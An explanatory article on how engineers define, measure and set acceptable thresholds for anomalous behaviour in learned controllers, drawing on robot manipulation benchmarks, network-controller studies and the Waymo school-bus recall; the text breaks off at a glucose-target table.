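# Acceptable risk thresholds for the anomalous behaviour of learned controllers

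## What counts as anomalous behaviour in a controller

A controller is the part of a machine that decides what the machine does next. A thermostat is a simple example, and the software that steers a driverless car, moves a robot arm or sets the speed at which a server sends data is more complicated. Engineers used to write such software as explicit rules or equations. They train a learned controller from data instead, usually as a neural network, and it may make many decisions a second with no person checking them. No learned controller keeps to its intended behaviour all the time, so the people who put one into service have to agree on what counts as anomalous behaviour before they can say how often, for how long and how badly it may stray.

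### The closed loop

A controller works in a closed loop. It observes, acts, and then observes a world that its action has changed. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) write the state at step t as xₜ, the action as uₜ = π(xₜ) and the next state as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). The policy π maps what the controller observes to what it does, and f stands for the physics of the machine and its surroundings. Problems can arise anywhere in the loop, so an odd action does not by itself point to a fault in the policy. The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis, mentions failed sensors, late feedback, and an internal model that no longer matches reality, such as one that treats a climbing aircraft as descending.

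An engineer who makes braking force proportional to closing speed can say what the brakes will do at any speed, and can often prove that the car will stop. Nobody has such a complete description of a trained policy. Its developers choose the data, the objective and the network, but training determines the responses, and there are far too many possible inputs to list. Proving how the policy will behave once it is trained is also hard. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, discuss Sage, a learned controller that sets the sending rate of an internet connection from 69 measured quantities. They judge verifying its throughput intractable, because an engineer would have to model the neural network together with the Linux kernel's timing, the queues along the route and a changing link, over hundreds of round trips.

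A trained policy also tends to repeat its errors in the same situations. With fixed weights, it responds to a given situation the same way each time, apart from any built-in randomness, whereas a worn bearing fails at a more or less random moment. Reliability engineers call this kind of failure systematic, which the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary defines as one that "consistently occurs under particular conditions" (Electropedia, *systematic failure*, 2015). Hè and colleagues found a clear example in Park, a learned controller that assigns jobs to servers. When short bursts of large jobs preceded a stream of small ones, Park sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers. A simple rule that picks the server that will finish soonest sent 81.1% of them to idle fast servers. On ordinary workloads, Park trailed its reference by only 0.3%. The error rate of such a controller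 therefore depends partly on its traffic and can rise without any change to the software.

Errors can compound in a control loop, because each action affects what the controller observes next. A policy that imitates an expert has learned from the states the expert visited, so one slightly wrong action can take it into an unfamiliar state, where its next action is likely to be worse. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that with continuous actions the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. They construct two possible systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart, and show that any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this worst case, as can ordinary imitation when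 the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states.

How much compounding errors matter on a given robot is an empirical question. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines why robots often succeed more when they carry out several actions before looking again. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, measures to reduce compounding errors changed that pattern much less than replacing a demonstrator who acted partly from memory with one who acted only on the current scene. The proof still shows that a small error measured step by step on recorded data does not guarantee a small error in the loop.

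### Anomalous compared with what

The word "anomalous" means little without a stated reference. In *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) noted that people used it for readings that exceeded some threshold, lay far from all the others, or disagreed with a trusted model. They also warned that a robot can behave anomalously many times without failing. For a controller, the reference is usually a written requirement, its training data, another controller, or its own earlier behaviour. Checks against any of the four sometimes flag strange but harmless actions and miss familiar but dangerous ones.

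Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The software had features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted the movements of other road users, after which it sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction and moved it out of the way. Waymo did not say in the filing which of these parts it had trained from data, so the case illustrates the vocabulary better than it supports any claim about learned policies.

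Driving on is plainly anomalous under the traffic code, but it looks like compliance with the requirement not to block priority vehicles. The manoeuvre is familiar and courteous, but dangerous beside a school bus. Written requirements also flag harmless behaviour. A car that crosses a solid line to get round a fallen branch on an empty road breaks a rule but endangers nobody. Engineers can write requirements formally, so that a program gives each recorded run a robustness margin (a signed number for how far the run satisfies or violates them), but any mistake in the requirement carries over into the margin.

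Gupta and colleagues proposed an early way to make the boundary between permitted and forbidden behaviour gradual. They described a space of all a robot's operating conditions, with dimensions such as load and joint rotation. This space contains a region of normal operation, surrounded by a wider region that the robot's factor of safety covers. Beyond the wider region they placed a "risk surface", on which risk rises as the robot moves further out. Their example was a car engine at the redline, where a brief moment may not indicate a problem but a longer stay is more suspicious. A monitor would add up how long or how often the robot occupied risky states and trigger an emergency stop at some cut-off. They offered this as an open problem rather than a working system. Nobody can test every configuration of a complicated robot, so most of the surface is unknown and engineers would have to learn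 or infer it.

A monitor that uses the training data as its reference needs no examples of failure, only a record of what the controller met when things went well. However, unfamiliar behaviour is not necessarily wrong. *EqC* (2026), a paper on robot learning, points out that an adaptable policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene on its own, and a human takeover would only get in the way. Runs in the standard set-up, meanwhile, often fail because an object slips, something blocks the view or small control errors build up. *EqC* therefore labels a run by whether the task failed, however odd the scene looked. *RAFAIL* (2026), on robotic manipulation, similarly notes that monitors that learn only from successful runs usually cannot tell a failure from a harmless deviation. These monitors do need little compute to run alongside a policy, and they can react before the task has failed.

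A controller's past behaviour is an easy reference to obtain, and it helped in the Waymo case. Engineers identified the fault in October 2025 while analysing why the cars were passing stopped buses more often. But comparison with the past detects change, which can be an improvement, as it was when the software was repaired. A controller that consistently goes wrong may give no signal. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) separates erratic failures from those in which a robot behaves consistently from moment to moment but makes no progress on its task. A consistency check misses the second kind, so somebody has to watch the robot for longer to notice the failure.

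Comparing a controller with another controller, or with human drivers, can also mislead, even though it takes account of the circumstances. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children in Austin on 12 January 2026. Four passenger vehicles then drove past the bus. Compared with them, the stationary Waymo car was anomalous, although it was obeying the law. The car sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, followed by another vehicle, which brought the total to six. Passing the bus was dangerous, but the comparison would have classed it as normal because most of the traffic did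 the same.

A more carefully chosen reference does better. Hè and colleagues built REGUARD, a system that searches for conditions in which a learned network controller performs much worse than it needs to. For each sequence of network conditions e, they run the learned controller and a few established, hand-written algorithms under identical conditions, and the best of those algorithms serves as the reference. With J for the total reward over the run, the regret is

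regret(e) = J(best reference, e) − J(learned controller, e).

They call a state risky only if the regret over the whole run reaches a set margin and the reference also outperforms the controller from that state. (Their printed formula contains only the regret condition; the accompanying text has both.)

Measuring regret against reference algorithms separates avoidable mistakes from hard situations. If a link goes dead, every algorithm scores badly, so the regret stays small and the controller isn't blamed. But on a fast link that dropped occasional packets, Sage backed off so sharply that its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a standard algorithm. Sage trailed the best reference by an average of 1.7% on ordinary traffic and by 63.8% in the scenarios that REGUARD found. Hè and colleagues then turned the risky states into simple rules that nudge the controller's action, and the first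 set of rules removed 80% of Sage's gap. The rules also helped in scenarios produced by other search methods, which is decent evidence that the label identifies real mistakes and not quirks of the search.

An earlier version of this distinction appears in work on safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by reward while trying to avoid damage. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 papers for *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* and found no general definition of risk. They proposed separating "domain risk", where the same action may turn out well or badly, from "policy risk", where a different action could have turned out better.

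REGUARD's label can miss safety problems in two ways. Measured regret is a lower bound, because the true optimum may be better than any algorithm in the portfolio, and a mistake goes undetected if the hand-written algorithms all share the controller's weakness. Regret also measures lost performance rather than harm, so a situation in which no algorithm could have done better is not labelled "risky", even though people can get hurt in it if the system is physical.

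### From deviation to accident

People often use "deviation", "failure", "hazard" and "accident" interchangeably, and the school bus example helps to distinguish them. Suppose an operator rules that a car which has stopped for a school bus may not roll more than half a metre until the bus's stop arm folds in. (The figure is invented, and the law has no such allowance.) A deviation is the time the car spends beyond that limit, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone is nearby.

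Electropedia's *failure* (2015) defines a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required". A failure occurs in some part of the system. In the autumn of 2025 the driving software failed, while on 12 January a person gave a wrong answer, and the resulting deviation looked much the same to a bystander. The University of York's *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* therefore tells engineers to look for sources of deviation in sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and infrastructure. A failure need not lead to a deviation. If the software wrongly decides to clear the way for the bus while a lorry blocks the lane, the car stays where it is.

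The *STPA Handbook* defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. It warns against defining hazards as component failures or departures from specified functions, because the specification may be wrong. Here, the hazard is a car moving past a bus while children may be crossing. It becomes a loss through something the operator does not control, such as a child stepping out. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo from Austin's school district (Austin ISD), describes a close call in which a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

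When Waymo filed its recall in December 2025, it knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour but no collisions, so counting only accidents would have missed the problem.

### Three thresholds

This example has three numbers, and people may call any of them "the threshold" in conversation. The half-metre is the behavioural limit, beyond which a deviation begins. The alarm threshold is the score at which a monitor warns or intervenes. For example, the monitor might estimate the probability that the bus is still loading and hold the car in place whenever the estimate is 0.3 or higher. The acceptance threshold is the highest rate of deviation or harm at which the fleet may enter or stay in service, such as 10 deviations in every 10,000 encounters with a stopped bus.

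Nuclear regulation has long distinguished between limits and alarms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* requires American reactors to have safety limits on important process variables and settings for automatic protective devices. Where a variable has both, the device must be set to correct the situation before the variable passes the limit. If the variable still passes the limit, the operator must shut the reactor down and get the regulator's permission before restarting it.

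The invented figures below show how changing one threshold at a time affects the bus example. A needless hold is a wait for a bus that has finished loading.

| Change | Deviations per 10,000 encounters | Needless holds per 10,000 encounters | Deviations accepted per 10,000 encounters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 10 | Fleet fails |
| Behavioural limit raised from 0.5 m to 2 m | 8 | 50 | 10 | Fleet passes |
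| Alarm threshold lowered from 0.3 to 0.1 | 8 | 400 | 10 | Fleet passes |
| Acceptance threshold raised from 10 to 25 | 20 | 50 | 25 | Fleet passes |

Each change moves only one of the three thresholds, and each turns a failing fleet into a passing one. Only lowering the alarm threshold changes what the cars do, and it causes 350 more needless holds. With the looser behavioural limit, the cars still creep forward as before, but the short movements no longer count as deviations. A deviation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the behavioural limit used to calculate it. The real counts differ partly for a similar reason. Waymo's 12 were citations up to 14 November 2025 that it linked to one software behaviour, whereas the Austin district counted 19 illegal passes from the start of the school year to 20 November.

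Waymo and the district disagreed about what rate of violations was acceptable. The district, which put the rate at 1.5 a week, demanded that the cars stay off the road during the school run until Waymo could guarantee they would obey the law. That amounts to an acceptance threshold of zero. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided on a recall. But the company considered its software fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

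In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after the fix. That is a bad sign, but it does not show that the rate went up, because the cars had run for about a year with the new software and only about two months with the faulty release, and the incident count does not include how many stopped buses they encountered in either period.

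## Measuring how often, how long and how badly a controller deviates

A count of school-bus incidents also leaves out how far and for how long each car rolled. Engineers measure frequency, distance and duration separately, and a controller can do well on one and badly on another. The arithmetic is easier with a robot arm. Suppose its operator sets a behavioural limit of 200 newtons on contact force, about the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase, and records the force throughout every run.

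### The basic measures

Let s(t) be the force at time t and L the limit. The excess is

e(t) = max(0, s(t) − L),

which is zero whenever the arm keeps within the limit. A deviation starts when the excess rises above zero and ends when it returns there. In a run of length T with n deviations, let dᵢ be the length of the i-th one.

Frequency is the number of deviations, n, divided by the hours of operation, the number of runs (robotics papers call a run an episode) or the number of opportunities to go wrong. "Per episode" can refer to the average number of deviations in an episode or to the share of episodes that contain any. If one episode in ten contains ten deviations and the others contain none, the average is one deviation per episode, but only 10% of episodes contain any.

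The other measures need only the recorded force. The table below applies them to two invented runs of ten seconds each. In the first run the arm strikes a shelf with 500 N for a tenth of a second, and in the second it leans on the shelf with 210 N for four seconds.

| Measure | Formula | 500 N for 0.1 s | 210 N for 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deviations | n | 1 | 1 |
| Fraction of time in deviation | Σdᵢ / T | 1% | 40% |
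| Longest unbroken deviation | max dᵢ | 0.1 s | 4 s |
| Peak depth | max e(t) | 300 N | 10 N |
| Depth integrated over time | ∫ e(t) dt | 30 N·s | 40 N·s |
| Worst fraction in a moving window of W = 1 s | max over t of (time in deviation from t − W to t) / W | 10% | 100% |

The blow is thirty times worse than the lean by peak depth, but the lean is a third worse by the integral, and the count is the same for both. The right measure depends on what the force can damage. Peak depth matters most for a glass that one hard knock can break, while the integral may be a better measure for a part that wears under load. The integral also lets duration make up for force, so 300 N too much for a tenth of a second counts the same as 10 N too much for three seconds. An operator needs a physical reason to treat these as equivalent before setting a limit that combines depth and duration in this way.

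Real controllers can differ in the same way. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained controllers to vary the output of a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear plant while keeping two temperatures within limits. One controller spent 8.0% of the time outside the limits on average and another spent 9.2%, but the second one's average distance beyond the limits was about 160 times as large.

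### Signal temporal logic and the robustness margin

A single force limit is simple to check, but many requirements depend on circumstances or the order of events. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing such requirements so that a program can check them against a recording. Its basic statements compare a measured signal with a number, as in "force < 200 N". Connectives (not, and, or, if–then) combine these statements, and temporal operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" specify when they must hold.

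Take the requirement that a cup must tilt by less than 15 degrees whenever the robot is carrying it. With G for "always", θ for the tilt and T for the end of the run, an engineer would write

G[0,T] ( carrying(t) ⇒ θ(t) < 15° ).

A program could check whether a run meets a requirement and answer only yes or no. The robustness margin also measures how far the run was from the opposite answer. For a requirement of the form "signal < limit", the margin at each moment is the limit minus the signal. "Not" flips the margin's sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "If a then b" means "not a, or b", so its margin is the larger of b's margin and the negative of a's margin. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

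Suppose the cup tilts by 6°, 19° and 11° at three recorded moments while the robot carries it, and by 70° once it lies in a dishwasher rack. With a 15° limit on tilt during carrying, the first three moments have margins of 9, −4 and 4 degrees. The last moment doesn't count because the requirement holds automatically when the robot isn't carrying the cup. An engineer can represent this by giving a true-or-false condition like "carrying" an unlimited margin, positive when true and negative when false. The smallest margin is −4, so the run violates the requirement by four degrees.

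For a plain "always below the limit" requirement, a negative margin is the peak depth with a minus sign. The margin is more informative when a run stays below the limit. With a 200 N limit, a run that reaches 199 N and one that reaches 20 N both have zero excess, but their margins are 1 N and 180 N, and an operator would want to know about the first. The margin does not depend on duration, so the 500 N blow has a margin of −300 N whether it lasts a tenth of a second or a minute.

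Combining requirements can mix units. Suppose the robot must keep its contact force below 200 N and also move no bystander object by 5 mm or more. Joining these requirements with "and" gives a combined margin equal to the smaller of the two individual margins, although one is in newtons and the other in metres. Shoving a vase by 50 mm gives −0.045, while exceeding the force limit by 1 N gives −1, so the trivial violation appears worse. The sign of the combined margin is a reliable indicator of whether the robot violated a requirement, but its size may mean very little as a measure of severity.

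### Unsafe successes in robot manipulation

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins on a common scale. It covers vision-language-action models, learned controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers usually score these models by whether the robot finished the task. SafeVLA-Bench keeps the tasks and the definition of success from two existing simulated benchmarks, records each run, and then checks the recordings against requirements written in signal temporal logic.

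There are eight kinds of requirement. Three limit contact force, one limits how far the robot may move objects unrelated to the task, and the rest concern the tilt of a carried object, slipping grasps, joint torque and collisions of the arm with itself. A set of rules selects the requirements that make sense for each task. For instance, the tilt limit does not apply when the robot puts a wine bottle into a rack, because the bottle has to tilt by about 60°.

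Fan and colleagues fixed the limits before testing any policy. They based the 200 N force limit on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, although the simulated scenes contain no people. The torque limit, 87 newton-metres, is the rating of four of the simulated arm's joints. The other limits are closer to informed guesses: 5 mm to separate touching an object from pushing it, 15° as a cautious sign that a drink might spill, and 2 cm of slip as evidence of a failing grip. They also tried a ninth requirement, on twisting loads, which was easy to program and flagged runs that the other requirements mostly missed. They left it out of the scores because they could not justify a limit for it.

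Their Violation Severity Index measures depth. For each requirement with a graded limit, let τ be the limit, s a value chosen to represent a clearly severe violation, and ρ the robustness margin of the run. The normalised depth is

d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / |s − τ|).

A run's score is its largest d over all the requirements that apply, and the index is the average score over all runs, with safe runs counted as zero. The severe value for contact force is 400 N, so the 210 N lean scores 0.05 and the 500 N blow scores 1, as would a 5,000 N blow. Any collision of the arm with itself also scores 1, because that requirement has no degrees of violation.

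The tabletop part of the study tested 18 policies with 800 runs each, and the kitchen part tested nine policies with 900 runs each. Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of their runs, yet between 18% and 28% of each policy's runs broke at least one requirement. In the kitchen, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one. Across both parts, 58% of failed runs had violations, compared with 22% of successful runs.

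These percentages are not accident rates, and some of the violations may have been hard to avoid. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a requirement. The task may need firm contact, or the limit may be wrong for it. Other violations were avoidable. When Fan and colleagues used their labels to train one policy to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones from the same starting position, its share of safe runs on a set of tabletop tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, though it succeeded slightly less often.

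Which policy performs best depends on the measure. The table below covers the four kitchen policies that Fan and colleagues tested from identical starting positions. The last column is the index divided by the share of unsafe runs, which gives the average depth among unsafe runs only.

| Policy | Successful runs | Unsafe runs | Successful but unsafe runs | Violation Severity Index | Average depth when unsafe |
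|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 55.9% | 12.3% | 0.318 | 0.57 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 48.8% | 19.8% | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 59.3% | 26.3% | 0.268 | 0.45 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 46.9% | 24.0% | 0.222 | 0.47 |

RLDX-1 had the fewest unsafe runs, π0 the fewest unsafe successes and π0.5 the shallowest violations. The result for π0 is misleading because it had few unsafe successes mainly because it had few successes of any kind, and 43.6% of its runs were both unsafe and unsuccessful. A team choosing a policy on the fourth column alone would pick the one with the deepest violations. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, one of the other five kitchen policies, had the highest success rate of all nine (81.9%) but ranked sixth by share of safe runs.

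A severity index can also reflect its scoring rules. OpenVLA-7B had the third-worst index of the 18 tabletop policies, at 0.174. Its arm collided with itself in about 7% of runs, and each of those runs automatically scored 1, so they account for roughly 0.07 of the 0.174. Whether such a collision is as bad as a 400 N blow to a shelf is a matter of definition, and Fan and colleagues warn that equal scores do not mean equal harm.

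How long a violation lasted depended strongly on its kind. In runs that broke the force limit, the median longest stretch above it was one control step (0.05 seconds) on the tabletop and four steps in the kitchen. The corresponding medians were 42 and 47 steps for objects pushed out of place, and 24 and 57 steps for carried objects that were tilted. The fraction of time spent in violation is therefore a poor measure for force, since a typical run with a force violation spent less than 2% of its steps above the limit. For displacement, it mostly reflects how early in the run the robot knocked the object, because nobody puts the object back.

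The absolute rates also depend heavily on the limits. In the kitchen, the average share of safe runs was 26.3% with a force limit of 100 N, 49.1% with 200 N and 76.8% with 500 N. Fan and colleagues consider the rankings stable under moderate changes to the limits, and the average result supports them. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84 over six altered sets of limits. But a third of those comparisons could not have changed, because no run came near the limit in question, and without them the average was 0.75. Force limits mattered most. When the limit rose to 500 N, the policy with the largest share of safe runs lost or had to share first place in all five sets of tasks, so the force limit should be settled before deciding which policy is safest.

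### Choosing the denominator

Suppose two robots each deviate in 2% of risky situations, independently each time. The first meets five such situations per run and the second meets twenty. The first will deviate at least once in about 10% of its runs and the second in about 33%. Measured per run, the second robot looks more than three times as bad, although both handle each situation equally well.

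Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, built a benchmark around this problem. They wrote safety rules in a related temporal logic that works with true-or-false conditions, such as "once the robot grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until release". Each rule has a trigger (here, the start of a grasp). For a rule φ, let N be the number of triggered events over all runs, V the number of violations and U the number of time steps in violation. Their two main measures are

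violations per triggered event = V / N, and exposure per triggered event = U / N.

They ran seven policies on 90 simulated tasks in the same two benchmark families that Fan and colleagues used. On kitchen tasks, the share of runs with at least one violation rose from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for the longest. Violations per triggered event rose less, from about 0.03 to 0.075. So the robots handled individual events less reliably in long tasks, but a large part of the fivefold increase came from encountering more events.

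In both benchmarks, Huang and colleagues found that the policies ranked in the same order whether violations were counted per episode or per triggered event. The choice of denominator matters more for explaining a rate and for applying it to a workplace where risky situations are more or less common than in the test.

Counting per opportunity also has drawbacks, because the controller's behaviour partly determines how many opportunities arise. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model, GR00T N1.5. From the least to the most successful version, task success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%. The amount of violation fell by 26%, but so did the number of triggered events, so violations per event stayed at about 0.05. They conclude that the model became more capable without becoming more reliable, which is correct per opportunity but understates the improvement. In this benchmark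 an unintended contact is itself a triggering event, and training on the target tasks halved the number of collision and contact events. A robot that makes half as many unintended contacts is safer for the people and objects around it, even if the same proportion of those contacts become violations.

A controller that does very little can have a low violation rate. A robot that freezes at the start of a task, for example, breaks no rule about grasping. Huang and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of a task's safety rules that a run triggers at least once, compared with human demonstrations of the task. A low violation rate is weak evidence that a controller is safe if coverage is also low. Failed runs triggered more events in total than successful ones, through repeated grasps and stray contacts, but covered fewer different rules.

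Violations per event can exceed one, so the measure need not be a probability. For the rule against touching clean items after raw food, the policies scored between 1.15 and 1.96, because one contamination can lead to several forbidden contacts. Huang and colleagues point out that violations of this rule also depend largely on how the designers laid out the raw food, so they treat its rate as a property of the benchmark.

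For the driverless cars, the rate of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered would best show whether the software had improved. A parent at one stop would care more about the number of illegal passes there per school year, which also depends on how many of the cars use the road. An operator can report both if it records encounters with stopped buses as well as illegal passes.

### Clusters that an average hides

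Suppose a warehouse robot has 20 deviations in 100 hours of operation, an average of 0.2 an hour. If 15 of them fall in the two hours after the floor has been polished, the rate in that window is 7.5 an hour, almost forty times the average. A manager who sees only the average will not learn that the robot should stay parked while the floor is slippery.

The worst rate in a moving window brings out such clusters. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses a version based on time steps. With vₖ equal to 1 if step k is in violation and 0 otherwise,

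PeakRisk = max over t of (1/W) · (vₜ₋W₊₁ + … + vₜ),

where the window W is 1,000 steps. Two further measures average the violation rate over the first 1,000 steps after each change of conditions, and over steps 3,000 to 5,000 after it.

Tomashevskiy's experiment is weak evidence that violations cluster after a change. It used a simulated car that learned to merge into traffic while the density, speed and aggressiveness of the other cars kept switching. Without added protection, the violation rate was 6.9% soon after a switch and 7.0% later on, and it reached 8.4% in the worst window. But in the main test the conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so the thousand steps after one switch contained about five hundred more switches, and the "early" and "late" periods hardly differed. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the measures do not isolate recovery from a single switch.

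Some of the published figures also conflict with the definitions. For the variant that only filters out unsafe actions, the worst window has a rate of 3.35%, but the average over windows of the same length after a switch is 5.1%, and a maximum cannot be lower than an average of the values it covers. The figures for the variant that only adjusts the reward have the same problem, so it is best not to compare the methods by their worst windows.

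A high worst-window rate can also arise by chance, because it is the maximum of many noisy values. If the warehouse robot's 20 deviations had fallen at random over the 100 hours, the worst two-hour window would usually have contained two or three. That is 1 to 1.5 an hour, already several times the average, but fifteen in two hours is far more than chance would plausibly produce. Shorter windows and longer records both raise the maximum relative to the average, so an operator should fix the window in advance and compare the result with what a steady rate would produce.

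Averages over a training period also mix different stages. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports how often a policy violated its safety constraint throughout training and how quickly it got back within the constraint afterwards. Both measures are useful for comparing training methods, particularly if the robot learns on real equipment. The finished controller's violation rate is a separate number and may be much lower.

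### Sampling, merging and simulation

The recording rate affects each measure differently. A recorder that reads the force 20 times a second gets two readings of the 0.1-second blow. One that reads it five times a second misses half of all such blows, and when it catches one, it counts the single reading as 0.2 seconds of force, so the integral comes out at 60 N·s instead of 30. Over many blows these errors cancel, and the average integral and fraction of time stay about right. But the count is about half what it should be, and the recorded peak for a single run is either correct or zero. The four-second lean looks almost the same at both rates, so a slow recorder makes controllers that hit things look better than they should in comparison with controllers that lean on them.

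Engineers often ignore very short deviations because they may be noise. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two control steps. This removed 64% of the force violations on the tabletop and 30% of those in the kitchen. The share of unsafe runs among the fifteen most successful tabletop policies fell from 18–28% to 10–22%. Violations that appear in a single reading therefore account for much of the main result, but a substantial part remains when they are excluded.

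The rule for merging separate deviations into one affects counts most. Suppose the force in the four-second lean dips to 199 N for 0.05 seconds after each full second. A literal count gives four deviations, the longest lasting one second. If the operator merges deviations less than a quarter of a second apart, there is one deviation lasting four seconds. The peak depth is 10 N either way, and the dips reduce the integral only from 40 to 38.5 N·s. Two companies with identical robots could report deviation rates that differ by a factor of four only because they use different merging rules.

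Huang and colleagues had to settle such questions for every rule. An ordinary monitor for a temporal-logic rule stops at the first violation, so they added a recovery condition after which it starts again. They count a change in what the gripper is holding only once it has lasted five frames of 0.05 seconds each. Their data give this window some support, since in recordings of whether objects were stable, noise lasted one or two frames and real periods of stability lasted at least seven. They found no such gap for unwanted contact, and chose to ignore contacts of up to 20 frames (one second) because that was the 90th percentile of the contact durations they measured.

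Human reviewers then checked the monitors' verdicts on human demonstrations. They confirmed all 81 violations the monitors had flagged and 19 cases the monitors had passed. Doubling the contact tolerance to 40 frames reduced agreement to 75%. The confirmed violations are good evidence against false alarms, but 19 cases are too few to show how many violations the monitors miss.

The two benchmarks consequently rank OpenVLA differently. It had the worst collision record of the seven policies that Huang and colleagues tested, both per triggered event and in duration. In Fan and colleagues' tabletop tests, it exceeded the 200 N force limit in about 9% of runs, the lowest rate of 18 policies. The first benchmark counts contacts that last more than a second, regardless of force, whereas the second counts forceful contacts of any duration. A robot that often leans on things but seldom strikes them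 hard would produce both results. Differences between the two sets of runs may also have contributed.

Simulators add errors that no counting rule can remove. Fan and colleagues caution that their physics engine computes contact forces once per step, which smooths short, hard impacts, so their measured size depends partly on the software. This affects peak force and the severity index most, while the position of a displaced object is much less sensitive. Some signals are harder to get on a real robot. Sensors on the arm cannot detect two other objects colliding, and only cameras or other external tracking can show that a bystander object has moved 5 mm. In a trial on a real arm, Fan and colleagues judged two of the requirements from video and found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs. The trial confirms that unsafe successes happen outside the simulator, but it is too small and too coarse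 to check the simulated rates.

A simplified simulator can also change the controller's behaviour. Simulating one manoeuvre in a detailed plant model took days, so Sun and colleagues trained their controllers on a fast approximation instead. In that approximation, their best controller spent only 0.15% of the time outside the temperature limits. They then trained a similar controller at a finer time resolution and connected it to the detailed model, with a cap on how fast its actions could change. When a temperature approached its limit, the controller began to oscillate and unsettled other parts of the plant. Sun and colleagues suspect that the approximation, built from recordings of smooth changes in power, did not capture how sharply a reactor responds to abrupt ones.

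## Limits that combine size and duration

The robot arm's 200 N limit does not distinguish a 500 N blow lasting a tenth of a second from a 210 N lean lasting four seconds, since both exceed it. An operator who worries only about the blow could raise the limit to 300 N, but the arm could then press on the shelf with 290 N indefinitely. A lower limit would flag more brief, harmless contacts. No single force limit works for every duration, because many objects can withstand a large load briefly or a small load for a long time, but not a large load for a long time.

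### Tolerance curves

A tolerance curve makes the permitted duration depend on the size of the deviation. For each depth m beyond the behavioural limit, the operator sets D(m), the longest unbroken time that the system may spend at least that far beyond it. D(m) decreases or stays the same as m grows. The depth usually varies during a deviation, so the system must stay within D(m) at every depth, not only at the peak. In practice, engineers pick a few depths, which makes the curve a step function. A program can then check it with one timer per step.

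A well-known example from the electrical industry is the ITI curve, which many engineers still call the CBEMA curve after the former name of the trade association that publishes it. It describes the supply voltages that computers and similar equipment should tolerate without interruption. On a 120-volt supply, the equipment should keep working through a total loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, a drop to 70% of the normal voltage for half a second, or a drop to 80% for ten seconds, and it should run indefinitely at 90%. The curve has this shape because a computer's power supply stores enough energy to bridge a very short gap.

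A limit on the integral of depth over time would suit this equipment poorly. Multiplying the percentage of voltage lost by the permitted duration in seconds gives 2 for the total loss, 15 for the drop to 70% and 200 for the drop to 80%. An integral limit strict enough for the total loss would rule out almost all of the shallow drops that the equipment can handle.

A tolerance curve doesn't account for repetition, because it applies to each deviation separately. Equipment that survives one 20-millisecond gap may not survive fifty of them in a minute. Where repeated deviations do cumulative harm, the operator also needs a limit on their total.

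### Glucose limits in diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it as a drug. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and a controller sets how much insulin a pump delivers. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much makes glucose low, which can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness within hours. The limits on low glucose are therefore much tighter than those on high glucose.

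*Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019) sets out the international targets below. Glucose is in milligrams per decilitre, and time below 70 includes time below 54.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Most adults with diabetes | Older or high-risk adults |
|---|---|---|
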